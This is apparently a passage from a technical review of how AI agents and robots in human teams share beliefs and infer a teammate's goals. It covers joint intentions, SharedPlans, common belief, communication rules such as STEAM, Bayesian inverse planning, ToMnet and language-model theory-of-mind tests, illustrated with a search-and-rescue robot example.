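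Smith and Cohen explain how such a team forms and breaks up through messages. When the searcher asks the robot to help find the person, she takes on the duties of a team member before it answers, including telling it if the search becomes pointless and repeating the request if she believes it did not get through. If the robot refuses, she is free of these duties. If it confirms, the two have a joint persistent goal.

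### SharedPlans: partial plans and helping

A joint persistent goal specifies what the members are trying to achieve but not how. They could therefore obstruct each other. For instance, the searcher might pile rubble in front of a door that the robot was about to use. Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus's theory of SharedPlans addresses this by requiring the members to agree on a recipe, the set of actions that make up the task.

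In a full SharedPlan, as Tambe summarises it, all members mutually believe that each intends the group to do the task, and they mutually believe in the same recipe. An individual or subgroup has a complete plan for each step, and the others only have to believe that some workable recipe for it exists. The searcher, for example, needs to know that the robot can search room 5, but not what path its camera will follow.

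Teams rarely have a full plan, so most of the theory is about partial ones. The recipe may have gaps, nobody may have taken on a step, or members may not yet have the mutual beliefs they need. If the searcher and the robot have not decided who will search room 6, they have a partial SharedPlan in which both intend that somebody will search it. Either can volunteer or ask the other.

This attitude of *intending that* something happen is the main difference from joint intentions. An ordinary intention is about one's own action, but an intention-that can be about a teammate's action and gives a team member a reason to help. At door 4, if the robot intended that the searcher open the door, it would have a reason to tell her about the jam, without any special rule about turns.

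Tambe points out that deciding to inform teammates takes more reasoning in a SharedPlan than under a joint intention. Under a joint intention, an agent that learns that the team has finished a step informs the others without further reasoning. In a SharedPlan, it first has to work out that the team cannot do the next step unless everyone knows the last one is finished. But an agent that reasons this way can also work out what else the team needs to know. For example, helicopter scouts meet their duty under a joint intention by reporting only that they have finished scouting, but the company also needs the enemy's coordinates to choose its positions.

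### Mutual belief and the coordinated attack

Both theories rely on mutual belief, also called common belief. Friedenberg and Halpern give the standard definition in *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*. Let E(p) mean that everyone in the group believes p. The group has a common belief in p if E(p), E(E(p)), E(E(E(p))) and so on are all true. For the searcher and the robot to have a common belief that the person is in room 5, both must believe it, both must believe that both believe it, and so on without end.

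The coordinated attack problem shows how hard mutual belief is to achieve. Two generals are camped on opposite hills with the enemy in the valley between them. They will win only if they attack at the same time, and they can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. One general sends word to attack at dawn. The other receives the message but knows that the sender cannot be sure it arrived, so sends back an acknowledgement. Now the second general cannot be sure that the acknowledgement arrived.

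No number of messages solves this. Suppose the generals had a procedure that guaranteed a joint attack once five messages had arrived. The general who sent the fifth message cannot tell whether it arrived, and so attacks either way. Since the procedure guarantees that they attack together, the other general must also attack even if the fifth message is lost, so the attack does not depend on that message. The same argument removes the fourth message, then the third, and so on until the generals attack without exchanging any messages, which they never agreed to do.

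Suppose the radio in the building loses one message in ten, independently. If the robot sends "person in room 5" three times, the chance that the searcher misses all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. She almost certainly knows where the person is. But if she and the robot take the remaining doubt seriously, they still lack mutual belief, and more messages will not change this. A robot that followed the theory strictly would exchange acknowledgements forever. Levesque and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that agents can always reach the correct mutual belief.

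Friedenberg and Halpern argue that joint behaviour often does not need common belief. In their example, General Y finds an enemy too strong for her troops and has to move on before General Z arrives the next day. She sets traps along the enemy's line of retreat and leaves a soldier to tell Z about them. At 11:30 the next morning, she receives a false report that Z has been captured. Z arrives at noon, hears about the traps and attacks, and the traps stop the enemy's retreat. The generals have clearly defeated the enemy together, yet they never had a common belief about it, because Z knew nothing about the enemy until noon and Y had given up hope by then.

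They instead had *action-stamped* common belief, in which each member needs the right beliefs only when that member acts. The beliefs are still nested without end, but the members do not need to hold them at the same time, and one reliable messenger can be enough. Full common belief is necessary only when the members have to act simultaneously. Action-stamped belief is enough if the robot marks the door of room 5 as searched and the searcher reads the mark 20 minutes later, but lifting a beam together on a count of three would need full common belief.

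### A requirement that follows from the definition

These theorems prove that agents with a joint persistent goal have certain mutual beliefs and a duty to restore those beliefs after one agent makes a private discovery. The mutual beliefs are part of the definition of a joint persistent goal. The theorems do not address how well two agents would do without such a goal, so they do not prove that teams need mutual awareness.

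The convoy example adds an argument about performance by showing how a pair without a joint commitment can split up, but it does not show how often this happens or how much it harms performance. Tambe's helicopter teams did fail in simulation, but Tambe lists these failures as a small sample to illustrate the problem. They show that a team can fail because a message was not sent, but not that mutual belief is the only remedy. The duty to inform would have prevented the company's detour, but so would an instruction to report every vehicle destroyed.

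The conclusion also changes with the definition. Friedenberg and Halpern weaken the definition of the relevant belief, which removes the need for ordinary common belief. Schönherr (2018), in *Lucky joint action*, goes further and argues that people can act jointly even when their intentions conflict, provided that by luck the conflict never becomes common knowledge. In such cases, knowing each other's intentions would have undermined the joint action.

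This tradition therefore offers little support for Gao and colleagues' claim that mutual awareness is a prerequisite for effective performance. It does specify what team members should tell one another and when, which is useful to a designer whether or not that claim is true.

### Common ground

Systems with unreliable radios and limited memory use something weaker than mutual belief. One way is to limit the nesting of beliefs to a few levels. For example, a robot could store what the searcher believes and what she believes about the robot's beliefs, but nothing deeper.

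Shared perception can make messages unnecessary. If the searcher and the robot are side by side when a door jams, and each can see the other looking at it, neither has to report it. Dust prevents this kind of shared perception for most of the search. Default assumptions also reduce the number of messages needed. If two members assume that every radio message arrives, each message that does arrive gives them a mutual belief. When a message is lost, the sender will wrongly think they have a mutual belief.

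The linguist Herbert Clark's idea of *common ground* brings these together. Common ground is the knowledge, facts and beliefs that the participants in a joint activity share. Wray, Kirk and Folsom-Kovarik (2022), in *Improving Common Ground in Human-Machine Teaming*, apply it to military teams and divide it by when the participants acquired it:

- Initial common ground is what each can assume the other knew beforehand, such as standard procedures from training.
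- Public events so far are what has happened between them, such as a message that both heard.
- The current state of the activity is what both can perceive now, together with the simple conclusions that follow from it.

Wray and colleagues give the example of a human operator and a software agent monitoring an airspace together. The agent wants to send a friendly aircraft to identify a possibly hostile one, but the operator orders a patrol instead. This disagreement could come from different gaps in common ground. The operator may not have noticed the possible threat, or may know that another unit is about to deal with it, in which case the agent could wrongly conclude from the order that the unidentified aircraft is harmless.

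They consider two kinds of gap especially serious. The first is that initial common ground is often weak, because procedures change and nobody writes down the norms people follow. The second is that humans and machines perceive the same situation very differently. They base these rankings on their experience building military systems, discussions with other experts and procurement documents, rather than on measurements of errors.

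The search has both problems. Suppose the robot reports that room 5 is "clear", meaning that its thermal camera found no warm body. The searcher takes "clear" to mean that somebody has looked under the rubble. She acknowledges the message, and both now believe they agree. More acknowledgements would not help, because they would confirm that the word was received without revealing that the two understand it differently.

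Wray and colleagues propose that the agent keep three models: *Me* for its own beliefs, *They* for what it thinks the teammate believes, and *We* for what it takes to be common ground. The robot would need to record one meaning of "clear" under *Me* and another under *They*, and leave the word out of *We* until the two had agreed on what it meant. They hypothesize that this would reduce misunderstandings, but did not test it.

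### Deciding when to speak

Messages take up time and attention, and on a battlefield they can give away a position. *On Acting Together* does not account for these drawbacks, and systems have handled them differently. According to *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011), Nicholas Jennings had agents report that they had achieved a joint goal as soon as they believed it. STEAM, the system that Tambe built after the helicopter failures, weighs the drawbacks of sending a message against those of staying silent.

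STEAM consists of about 300 general rules that Tambe added to Soar, an existing architecture for AI agents. Tambe used it for the attack helicopters, for transport helicopters with escorts, and for simulated robot soccer. STEAM marks certain plans as team plans, which agents can carry out only after forming a joint intention. Each agent has its own copy of a "team state", a model of what the team mutually believes, and can change it only through a team plan. Agents also keep track of whether their teammates still intend to do their part, without working out the details of how they will do it. If the scout crashes, the others can recognise that they will never get its report, and they form a joint intention to replan. One of them can then volunteer to scout.

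STEAM's rule for messages compares the expected cost of miscoordination with the cost of communicating. In a simplified form, an agent should speak if

`p × L > C`

where p is the chance that the teammate is wrong about something, L is what the team would lose as a result, and C is the cost of the message.

The robot at door 4 estimates a 0.3 chance that the searcher wrongly believes it has moved on. If she does, the team will lose 10 minutes, so the expected loss from staying silent is 0.3 × 10 = 3 minutes. A radio call would interrupt her for only 1 minute, so the robot calls. It would stay silent if the chance were below 0.1, for instance because she had just asked about the door.

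The robot can use the same calculation to decide when to stop repeating itself. If the radio loses one message in ten, a call has a 0.9 chance of getting through and saves 2.7 minutes on average, which is still worth the interruption. After the call, the chance that she is wrong falls to 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, and the expected loss to 0.3 minutes. A second call would not save enough time to justify another interruption, so the robot makes only one. If an injured person were behind the door and the loss counted as 60 minutes, the expected loss after one call would still be 1.8 minutes, so a second call would be worthwhile, but not a third. The agents never reach mutual belief in either case, and the robot stops calling once the added certainty no longer justifies an interruption.

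The result is only as accurate as the estimates behind it. The loss varies, and so does the disruption from interrupting, which is much greater while the searcher is holding up a beam than while she is resting. The robot has to estimate the chance that she is wrong from its model of her.

### A shared model for robots and people

Matthias Scheutz, Scott DeLoach and Julie Adams designed a framework in 2017 for giving robots the kind of shared mental model that psychologists had described in human teams. It has five sets of logical statements, which cover all the parts of a teammate model and some of the team's rules as well:

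| Part of the framework | What the robot could store |
|---|---|
| Capabilities and tendencies | The searcher can open jammed doors; she tends to finish a room before leaving it |
| Current states | Her beliefs, goals and plans; her workload and exhaustion |
| Norms and obligations | Whoever finds a person must report it |
| Activities and equipment | Opening a jammed door requires a crowbar |
| Roles | The searcher directs the robot |

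Including workload and exhaustion adds status, which BDI left out. Rules then update the model. A robot believes what it hears a teammate say, on the assumption that team members are truthful. If one member proposes a goal and another accepts, both believe that the second now has that goal. The duty to inform is also a rule. An order to go somewhere implies that whoever gave it wants to know when the robot gets there, so the robot intends to report its arrival.

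In the framework, robots can share one model that all of them read and update, whereas each human has a separate one in their head. Suppose that three members of a five-person team hear that a room has collapsed. Under the framework's formulas, each of the three would need to store 11 items, or 33 in total: the fact itself, that the two others who heard it believe it, that the two who did not hear believe the room is intact, and six items about what those who heard believe about one another's beliefs. Three robots with a shared model would need only three items in total, the fact and the mistaken belief of each of the two teammates who did not hear. This reduction depends on all the robots having the same beliefs, an assumption that fails while a robot is out of radio contact.

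A robot that cannot send a message can still use what it knows about a teammate's beliefs to adapt to gaps in the teammate's knowledge. In one worked example, a paramedic needs a medical kit, and two robots each have one. The nearer robot knows that the paramedic believes the farther robot has a kit, but has no reason to think the paramedic knows about its own. It predicts that the paramedic will walk toward the farther robot, so it takes its own kit to another location that needs one, and the farther robot sets off to meet the paramedic.

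Scheutz, DeLoach and Adams had implemented only parts of the framework at that point. They also tell a story about a contaminated football stadium, in which robots with a shared model interrupt people less and get supplies to a victim sooner than robots without one. The story illustrates what the model is for, but it is not evidence of a benefit, because they wrote both versions.

### Coordinators that correct false beliefs

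In the systems above, the members decide when to speak. An AI coordinator can instead watch the team, without doing any of the task, and step in when a member has a mistaken belief. In *Effective Teamwork Using a Theory of Mind Over Plans*, a 2024 MIT doctoral thesis, Zhang develops a coordinator called TARS and a teammate called EPike. EPike adapts its actions to the other members and communicates to align their beliefs.

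Most earlier work on modelling beliefs in teams represented beliefs about the state of the world, such as whether a door is jammed. Zhang argues that agents also have to reason about what their teammates believe about plans, including which plans would succeed and which one the team is following. The searcher was wrong about where the robot was, but the team lost time because she also wrongly believed they were still following a plan in which the robot did not need her.

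TARS cannot observe people's beliefs and may not observe all their actions, so it assigns probabilities to the team's possible mental states. It intervenes only when the risk of failure exceeds a set threshold. Suppose it estimates a 0.3 probability that the searcher has the wrong plan in mind, and a 0.5 probability that the team would then run out of time. If nothing else can go wrong, the risk of failure is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. TARS would inform her if the threshold were 0.1, but not if it were 0.2. Somebody has to choose the acceptable level of risk, whereas STEAM's rule requires a numerical penalty for each failure.

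Zhang reports that both systems were effective in VirtualHome, a simulated household in which the people and tasks are also simulated. This is weaker evidence that they would work in real teams, whose members may ignore or resent a correction.

MIT AeroAstro describes a significant limitation of an assistant of this kind by Zhang, Brian Williams and colleagues. The assistant infers what people believe by choosing from a list of possible beliefs that it has in advance. If the searcher thought the corridor had only five rooms and this belief was not on the list, the assistant would have to explain her behaviour by another belief and might correct the wrong one. The researchers hope to use machine learning to generate new possible beliefs during the task. They also want to handle more complex plans and reduce computation.

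## Inferring a teammate's goals and beliefs from actions

STEAM's rule for messages requires estimating how likely a teammate is to be wrong about something. The robot cannot ask the searcher without interrupting her, but it can sometimes see what she does. Inverse planning estimates which goals and beliefs probably led to someone's actions, the reverse of ordinary planning, which works out actions from goals and beliefs. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed it as a model of how people understand one another.

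### From a step to a goal

Countless combinations of goals and beliefs could explain any action. Inverse planning narrows them down by assuming that people act roughly rationally, which *Satisficing Mentalizing* (2019) calls the principle of rationality. Bayes' rule then gives

`P(goal, belief | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal, belief) × P(goal, belief)`

The last term is the prior, the probability of a goal and belief before the observer has seen anything. The term before it is the likelihood, the probability that someone with that goal and belief would act this way. The ∝ sign means the observer has to rescale the results to add up to 1.

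The likelihood usually comes from a softmax rule:

`P(action | goal, belief) = exp(β × value of the action) / sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions`

The value measures how well the action would serve the goal if the belief were true. The number β sets how rational the person is. At zero they act at random, and at very high values they always choose the best action.

Suppose only rooms 5 and 6 are left, and the searcher is in the corridor between their doors. The dust has thinned enough for the robot to see her, and the robot considers both rooms equally likely. She takes a step toward room 6. If she is going to room 6, this step is worth 1.4 points more than a step the other way, and the softmax rule with β = 1 gives it a probability of 0.8. If she is going to room 5, the step is worth 0.85 points less than a step the other way, but it still has a probability of 0.3 because she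 might be stepping around rubble.

The probability that she is going to room 6 is now 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.73. After a second step in the same direction, it is 0.5 × 0.64 / (0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.09) = 0.88.

These results depend on β and on the prior. With β = 2, a single step would raise the probability to 0.86, so a robot that overestimates how directly people walk to their goals will become confident too early. The prior can also differ between goals. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) gives nearer goals a higher one.

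### When the searcher is wrong about a door

Now suppose a beam has fallen behind the door of room 6, and nobody can get in. The robot has scanned the door and knows this, but the searcher does not. She takes the same two steps toward room 6.

A robot that assumes she knows about the beam will infer the wrong goal. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, an agent cannot intend what it believes to be impossible, so the robot gives room 6 a prior of zero, and watching her take more steps cannot raise it. The robot concludes that she is going to room 5 but walking the wrong way.

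To avoid this mistake, the robot has to treat her belief as unknown too. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that she knows about the beam. If she knows, she must be going to room 5. If she doesn't, the two rooms are equally likely.

| Her goal and belief | Prior | Likelihood of two steps | Prior × likelihood | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room 6, thinks it is open | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.160 | 0.70 |
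| Room 5, thinks room 6 is open | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.023 | 0.10 |
| Room 5, knows room 6 is blocked | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.045 | 0.20 |

The robot now infers that she is probably going to room 6, and its estimate of the chance that she does not know about the beam has risen from 0.5 to 0.8. If a wasted trip to the door would take her four minutes, staying silent would lose an expected 0.70 × 4 = 2.8 minutes. That is more than the one minute a radio call would take, so the robot should call.

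The same problem arises when people ask AI agents for help. In an example from *BASIS* (2026), a user asks an agent to reinstall a software package that is already installed. The program cannot find the package because it is running in a different Python environment. To help, the agent has to infer the mistaken belief behind the request and switch environments.

### Bayesian theory of mind

*Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) presented a model that infers beliefs and desires together. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) tested a version of it against human judgement. In the main example, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it to look behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Observers conclude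 that he wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find a Mexican truck, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene.

The model reaches the same conclusion from three assumptions about the student: he sees whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs rationally from what he sees, and plans efficiently given his beliefs and desires. An observer can therefore infer someone's beliefs from what they could have seen as well as from what they do.

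Sixteen people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 such scenarios. Their average ratings correlated with the model's at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. A version that assumed the student always knew the truth was worse even at inferring desires (0.72), and its correlation for beliefs was roughly zero. Predictions based on simple motion cues, such as whether the student moved toward a truck, were almost as good as the full model's for beliefs (0.77) but much worse for desires (0.62).

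In a second experiment, people could not see where the food carts were and had to infer their locations from how someone searched for them. The model's answers correlated with theirs at 0.91. A robot could use this kind of inference to learn about the building. If the searcher looks through a doorway and walks straight on, she has probably seen that there is nothing to do in that room.

The correlations show that the model's inferences match those of human observers, but not that they are correct. The "student" was an animated triangle, so it had no real beliefs to check the inferences against. Baker and colleagues also left out five scenarios in which the triangle did not move as a rational agent would, and real teammates will sometimes move that way.

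### Bayesian delegation

In *Too many cooks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) used inverse planning to let software agents share work without communicating. Their agents prepare meals in a grid-shaped kitchen based on the video game Overcooked. Each agent keeps a probability for each possible assignment of agents to the available sub-tasks. If the searcher and the robot had two rooms left, there would be four assignments: she takes room 5 and the robot room 6, the reverse, both take room 5, or both take room 6.

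After every move, the agent updates these probabilities with a softmax rule and acts on the most probable assignment. If that assignment puts both agents on the same sub-task, the agent works out a joint plan and does its own part. Otherwise, it plans its own sub-task while staying out of the other agent's way.

Across nine combinations of kitchen and recipe, pairs of these agents took 35.3 time steps on average, while pairs that chose whatever they could finish fastest took 71.1. A version that started with the same priors but never updated them took 37.6, so watching the partner saved about 6 per cent of the steps. Most of the advantage over the simpler agents came from other parts of the design, such as a good initial guess about who would do what. Watching saved more in teams of three, about a sixth of the steps (34.5 against 41.3).

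Forty-five participants watched six scenes, rather than playing with these agents, and judged which sub-task each agent was doing. Bayesian delegation matched their judgements better than the four alternatives did.

The method has two limitations that would matter in the corridor. Every agent sees the whole kitchen, so the method cannot represent the searcher's false belief about room 6. The agents also cannot tell when they have finished their own part of a shared sub-task. A robot with this flaw might expect the searcher to stay at door 4 after she had opened it.

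### ToMnet

The methods so far rely on a designer to specify how people plan. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, instead trained a neural network called ToMnet to predict agents by watching many of them. It has three parts:

- The character net summarises what an agent is like from its past behaviour.
- The mental state net summarises the agent's current state of mind from what it has done so far in this episode.
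- The prediction net combines both summaries with the current scene to predict what the agent will do.

The character net works like a mental model, and the mental state net works like situation awareness. ToMnet also detected agent habits that its designers had not noticed. It sorted one type of maze-exploring agent into two groups, one that followed the left-hand wall and one that followed the right-hand wall.

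Rabinowitz and colleagues tested ToMnet on false beliefs with a version of the Sally-Anne test, in which someone moves an object while its owner is away. In their version, an agent sees the object it wants but must first go elsewhere, and the object may move in the meantime. If the agent doesn't see the move, it still heads for the old location. ToMnet, which was shown the move, correctly predicted this, even when its training had included no such moves. But it did not learn a sharp limit to what the agent could see, and it overestimated how much moves far from the agent would affect its behavior.

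To state an agent's beliefs as well as predict its actions, ToMnet had to be trained on agents that reported their beliefs at every step. A searcher cannot supply such reports while moving rubble, and Rabinowitz and colleagues expect this approach will not scale in its current form. ToMnet also had a full view of the grid, unlike a robot in a dusty corridor. According to *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023), it also needs a large amount of training data.

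Later work has extended both approaches. *ToMCAT* (2025) adapts ToMnet to teams, using one model to predict several types of teammate. *AutoToM* (2025) builds and adjusts the Bayesian model automatically, so designers need not write one for each situation. Language models can also infer goals and beliefs, though *MindPower* (2025) found that open-source models that process images performed well only when these were stated in words.

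### Estimating awareness from a robot's limited view

*Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams* (Kolb and Feigh, 2024) is an early attempt to estimate what real people know from what a robot can see. Participants played a version of Overcooked with a robot teammate. Together they put ingredients in a pot, waited for the soup to cook, and served it, but they could not communicate. Each person did two practice runs, then four 90-second rounds in different kitchens.

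The participants saw only a half-circle in front of them, four squares deep. Both players could also see each other's position, the floor plan, the pot and the serving station at all times. The robot followed fixed rules and did not use its estimates of the person's beliefs during play. Kolb and Feigh replayed the recordings and calculated what the robot would have inferred under 14 fields of view.

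The researchers measured what people actually knew with Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The game paused every 30 seconds for up to two multiple-choice questions. Some were about the state of the kitchen, such as where the closest tomato was, and others were about what that state meant, such as how many more soups the team could make. Nearly correct answers about locations earned partial credit.

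To estimate a person's beliefs, the robot recorded the objects it had seen, then kept a separate record of those that had also been in the person's view. Either hand-written rules or the language model GPT-4 used this second record to predict how the person would answer. This method relies on what people could have seen, whereas inverse planning reasons backwards from what they did.

Kolb and Feigh excluded 11 of the 42 participants because they did not finish or did no better than chance on the questions. The predictions agreed with the remaining 31 participants' answers about 50 to 75 per cent of the time. Limiting the robot's view lowered agreement only slightly, although Kolb and Feigh had expected a sharp drop. They found no meaningful difference between the rules and GPT-4, but they reported in their conference poster that GPT-4 did better when the robot could see more.

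The results are less encouraging than their robustness suggests. When the robot could see everything, modelling the person's limited view predicted their answers almost exactly as well as assuming they knew the true state of the kitchen. Kolb and Feigh explain that players soon saw any change that mattered to the questions but did not always remember it. The model did not account for forgetting or inattention. Excluding people who scored at chance probably also removed some of the people with the poorest awareness, whom a robot would most need to understand.

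The method would still have helped at door 4. The robot would have recorded that the searcher had never seen the jammed door, so it would have had no reason to think she knew about it. But it would not have worked out that she took the silence to mean the robot was in room 5.

*Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (Kolb, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a robot can infer a person's beliefs about where objects are in a simulated 3D house. The person leaves the house tidy and returns to find most objects in new places. The robot follows them with a camera, estimates where they walked while out of sight, and works out which objects they must have seen. Its estimates of where the person thought each object was were off by about 0.36 metres on average. Giving the robot perfect object detection and knowledge of the person's movements did not reduce this error,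 so better cameras would probably not help much.

The robot then used a language model to decide which moved objects to mention when the person started a task such as cooking. When it considered the objects one at a time, 77 per cent of those it chose were relevant, but it found only 41 per cent of the relevant ones. When it considered them all at once, only 56 per cent of its choices were relevant, but it found 86 per cent of the relevant objects. Kolb and colleagues prefer considering objects one at a time because they expect people to mind wrong suggestions more than missing ones. *MindHelper* (2026) requires its robots to stay silent about a false belief until it stops someone from getting on with their task.

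Kolb and colleagues also ran the system on a real robot, but the accuracy figures come from the simulation. The simulated person noticed everything in view and updated their beliefs the same way the robot did. The 2024 study found that real people do not do this. According to Kolb and colleagues, nobody has collected data on what people are aware of in a realistic home or workplace, so it is unclear how large the error would be with a real person.

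### Where the inference breaks down

Several mental states can explain the same action equally well. When the searcher heard the robot's motors stop, the silence was equally likely whether the robot was waiting at a jammed door or had driven out of earshot. Evidence that is equally likely under both explanations does not change their probabilities. If she had thought there was a 0.9 chance that the robot had moved on, because she did not know that it stops at jammed doors, her estimate would still have been 0.9 after an hour of silence.

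Teammates can reduce this ambiguity by acting to reveal their goals. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) studies cases where two actions serve the current task equally well. A robot that infers goals only from an action's efficiency cannot learn more from such a choice. But if the person deliberately picks the more informative action, and the robot expects this, one move can be enough to reveal the goal. The searcher could, for example, walk along the side of the corridor nearest the door she wants. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), the robot instead acts so that the person's next choice reveals their goal.

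The softmax rule allows for random mistakes, but many human mistakes are systematic. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes someone who eats at a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A model without temptation infers that they prefer doughnuts, while a model that allows for giving in to temptation assigns a probability of 0.59 to their preferring the café. A similar problem arises when someone is still learning a task. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves that some guarantees about inferring such a person's preferences are impossible. In the corridor, a hesitant step might come from inexperience or tired arms and have nothing to do with which room the searcher wants.

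Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that more observation cannot solve this problem by itself. A searcher who walks to room 6 may want to get there and plan well, or want to avoid it and plan as badly as possible. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation. Preferring the simpler one does not help either, because the absurd explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. The observer therefore has to assume something about how people plan. The choice of explanation does not change predictions of where the searcher will go next, but it does change how a robot should help her. The robot should clear her path if she wants to reach the room and block it if she wants to avoid the room.

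The robot's limited view causes further errors. In one of Kolb and Feigh's examples, a player puts down a plate where the robot cannot see it. The robot continues to record the player as holding the plate, and copies this mistake into its record of what the player believes. Because that record contains only things the robot has seen, it also omits anything that only the person knows. If the searcher headed for room 6 because she had found a hole in its wall that the robot had not seen, the robot would wrongly infer that she was mistaken.

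Some systems try to infer what a teammate is doing out of sight. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) describes an agent for Overcooked that estimates which two-by-two block of squares an unseen partner is in. The agent also predicts the partner's next actions and, separately, their general habits. The predictions of habits held up better than those of actions further into the future.

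Finally, the number of possibilities the robot must compare grows quickly. If the searcher might believe each of six doors is open or blocked, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible sets of beliefs. With six possible goals, this gives 384 combinations. If the robot also considers what she thinks it believes about the doors, there are 384 × 64 = 24,576, and it has to work out how she would plan under each. In Baker and colleagues' model, the observer reasons about someone who does not reason about the observer. They point out that exact planning under uncertainty is intractable in general, though approximate methods can handle problems with millions of states. ToMnet does most of its computation in training to avoid planning during use, but its predictions depend on having trained on agents similar to the teammate it meets.

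## How well language models infer what a teammate thinks

Inverse planning requires a designer to list the goals and beliefs a person might have and specify how people act on them. A language model can propose these goals and beliefs itself, and it can use what people say as well as what they do. To model a teammate, a robot gives the language model a record of messages and actions. The model writes several hypotheses about what the teammate wants and believes, then rates how well each fits the record. The robot adds the best hypotheses, or a probability for each, to the information the model uses to choose the next action.

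Suppose the robot is waiting at door 4 and the searcher asks over the radio how room 5 looks. A language model can infer from the question that she probably thinks the robot is in room 5, which a robot could not infer from her movements alone. Before she asked, the robot put the probability that she believed this at 0.3. If the language model estimates that she would ask the question with probability 0.6 if she held the belief and 0.05 if she did not, the probability rises to 0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 0.84.

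*Agentic Large Language Models* describes a method called thought-tracing, in which a model writes several hypotheses about someone's mental state and adjusts how much weight to give each one based on what the person does. On several tests, models using this method outperformed reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 while writing less. In a separate comparison, reasoning models often became less accurate the longer they reasoned about other minds.

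The robot needs three abilities that tests often merge. It has to answer questions about mental states, such as where the searcher thinks it is. It also has to keep those answers up to date during the task and act on them, here by calling her. Riemer and colleagues call predicting another agent's behaviour "literal" theory of mind and adapting one's own behaviour to it "functional" theory of mind, and *DialToM* (2026) adopts these terms. In their example, a person who notices that a rock-paper-scissors opponent always plays rock will play paper, but a language model may correctly predict rock and then play scissors.

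### Answering questions about beliefs

In most tests of the first ability, the model reads a short story in which a character holds a false belief, as in the Sally-Anne test, and then answers a question about what the character thinks. Michal Kosinski reported in 2023 that models such as GPT-3.5 passed classic versions without being trained for them. Leading models now match people on many such tests.

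A high score may only mean that the model has learned the pattern of the story, since the classic stories and their answers are widely available online. Researchers have checked this by changing details so that the right answer reverses. If a cupboard has transparent doors, for example, the character can see what is inside and has no false belief. Such changes sharply lowered models' scores. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) takes two criteria for a valid test from Quesque and Rossetti. The test must require separating someone else's mental state from one's own knowledge, and it must not be possible to pass it through simpler processes such as keyword matching.

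A model that fails a changed story may still be able to represent beliefs. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes research that traced many of these errors to a poor understanding of the physical world. A model may keep track of who believes what but fail to infer that a person can see into a transparent bag. The robot would make a similar error if it failed to infer that the searcher cannot see door 4 through the dust.

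Researchers have found more direct evidence inside the models. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes how Zhu and colleagues gave false-belief stories to two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, and trained simple classifiers (probes) on their internal activity. The probes could detect what the character believed separately from what was true in the story. Because a probe can detect information that a model never uses, the researchers also shifted the models' activity in the directions the probes had found. This changed the models' performance, even on tasks that were not used to train the probes.

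Bortoletto and colleagues found that language models' representations of other people's beliefs become more reliable with larger model size and instruction tuning. But irrelevant changes in wording disrupted these representations, while the models' representations of the facts stayed fairly stable.

These results suggest that models do more than match surface patterns, because a model that only recognised familiar stories would not need a separate record of what the character believes. They do not show that a model uses this record when it works with a teammate. To test that, researchers would have to alter the record while the model played a cooperative game such as Hanabi, and *Agentic Large Language Models* identifies no such experiment.

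### Keeping track during a task

Teammates leave unsaid much of the information that a story would usually give its reader. In *Humans' ALMANAC*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) recorded what 50 people were thinking as they worked in pairs on the Map Task, a classic social science exercise. The guide in each pair had a map showing a route. The follower had a map without the route and had to draw it from the guide's typed messages. In about half the sessions, the guide could watch the drawing.

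When the route was 25, 50 and 75 per cent drawn, both participants recorded a short spoken report on the team's goal, their partner's intention and their own reasoning. After the task, they reviewed every action and chose a label for each of the three, using the reports as reminders. This produced 2,987 labelled actions.

Chen and colleagues then asked language models to predict a participant's next labels from the session so far. The table shows how often GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6-35B, all general-purpose models, were right. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since. The last column shows how common the most frequent label was in the test sessions, averaged over both roles. A model that always gave that label would get roughly this score.

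| What the model predicted | Guide | Follower | Most frequent label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team goal, such as "clear on what to do" | 35–56% | 64–75% | 57% |
| Partner intent, such as "understood and aligned" | 34–58% | 67–76% | 65% |
| Self-reasoning, such as "executing agreed plan" | 23–32% | 52–60% | 42% |

The models predicted followers' thinking somewhat better than always giving the same answer would, but they mostly did worse than that for guides, although the labels may be distributed differently in the two roles. Chen and colleagues suggest that followers are easier to predict because their thinking responds to explicit instructions, whereas guides plan routes and monitor their partner without saying so. People's private reasons for acting were hardest to predict in both roles. After training on other sessions, a small model, Qwen3-4B, reached 65 to 88 per cent for followers but did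 no better than the larger models for guides.

Even these scores may overstate how well a robot would do, because the models also received the participant's earlier labels, and a searcher moving rubble would not keep reporting what she thinks.

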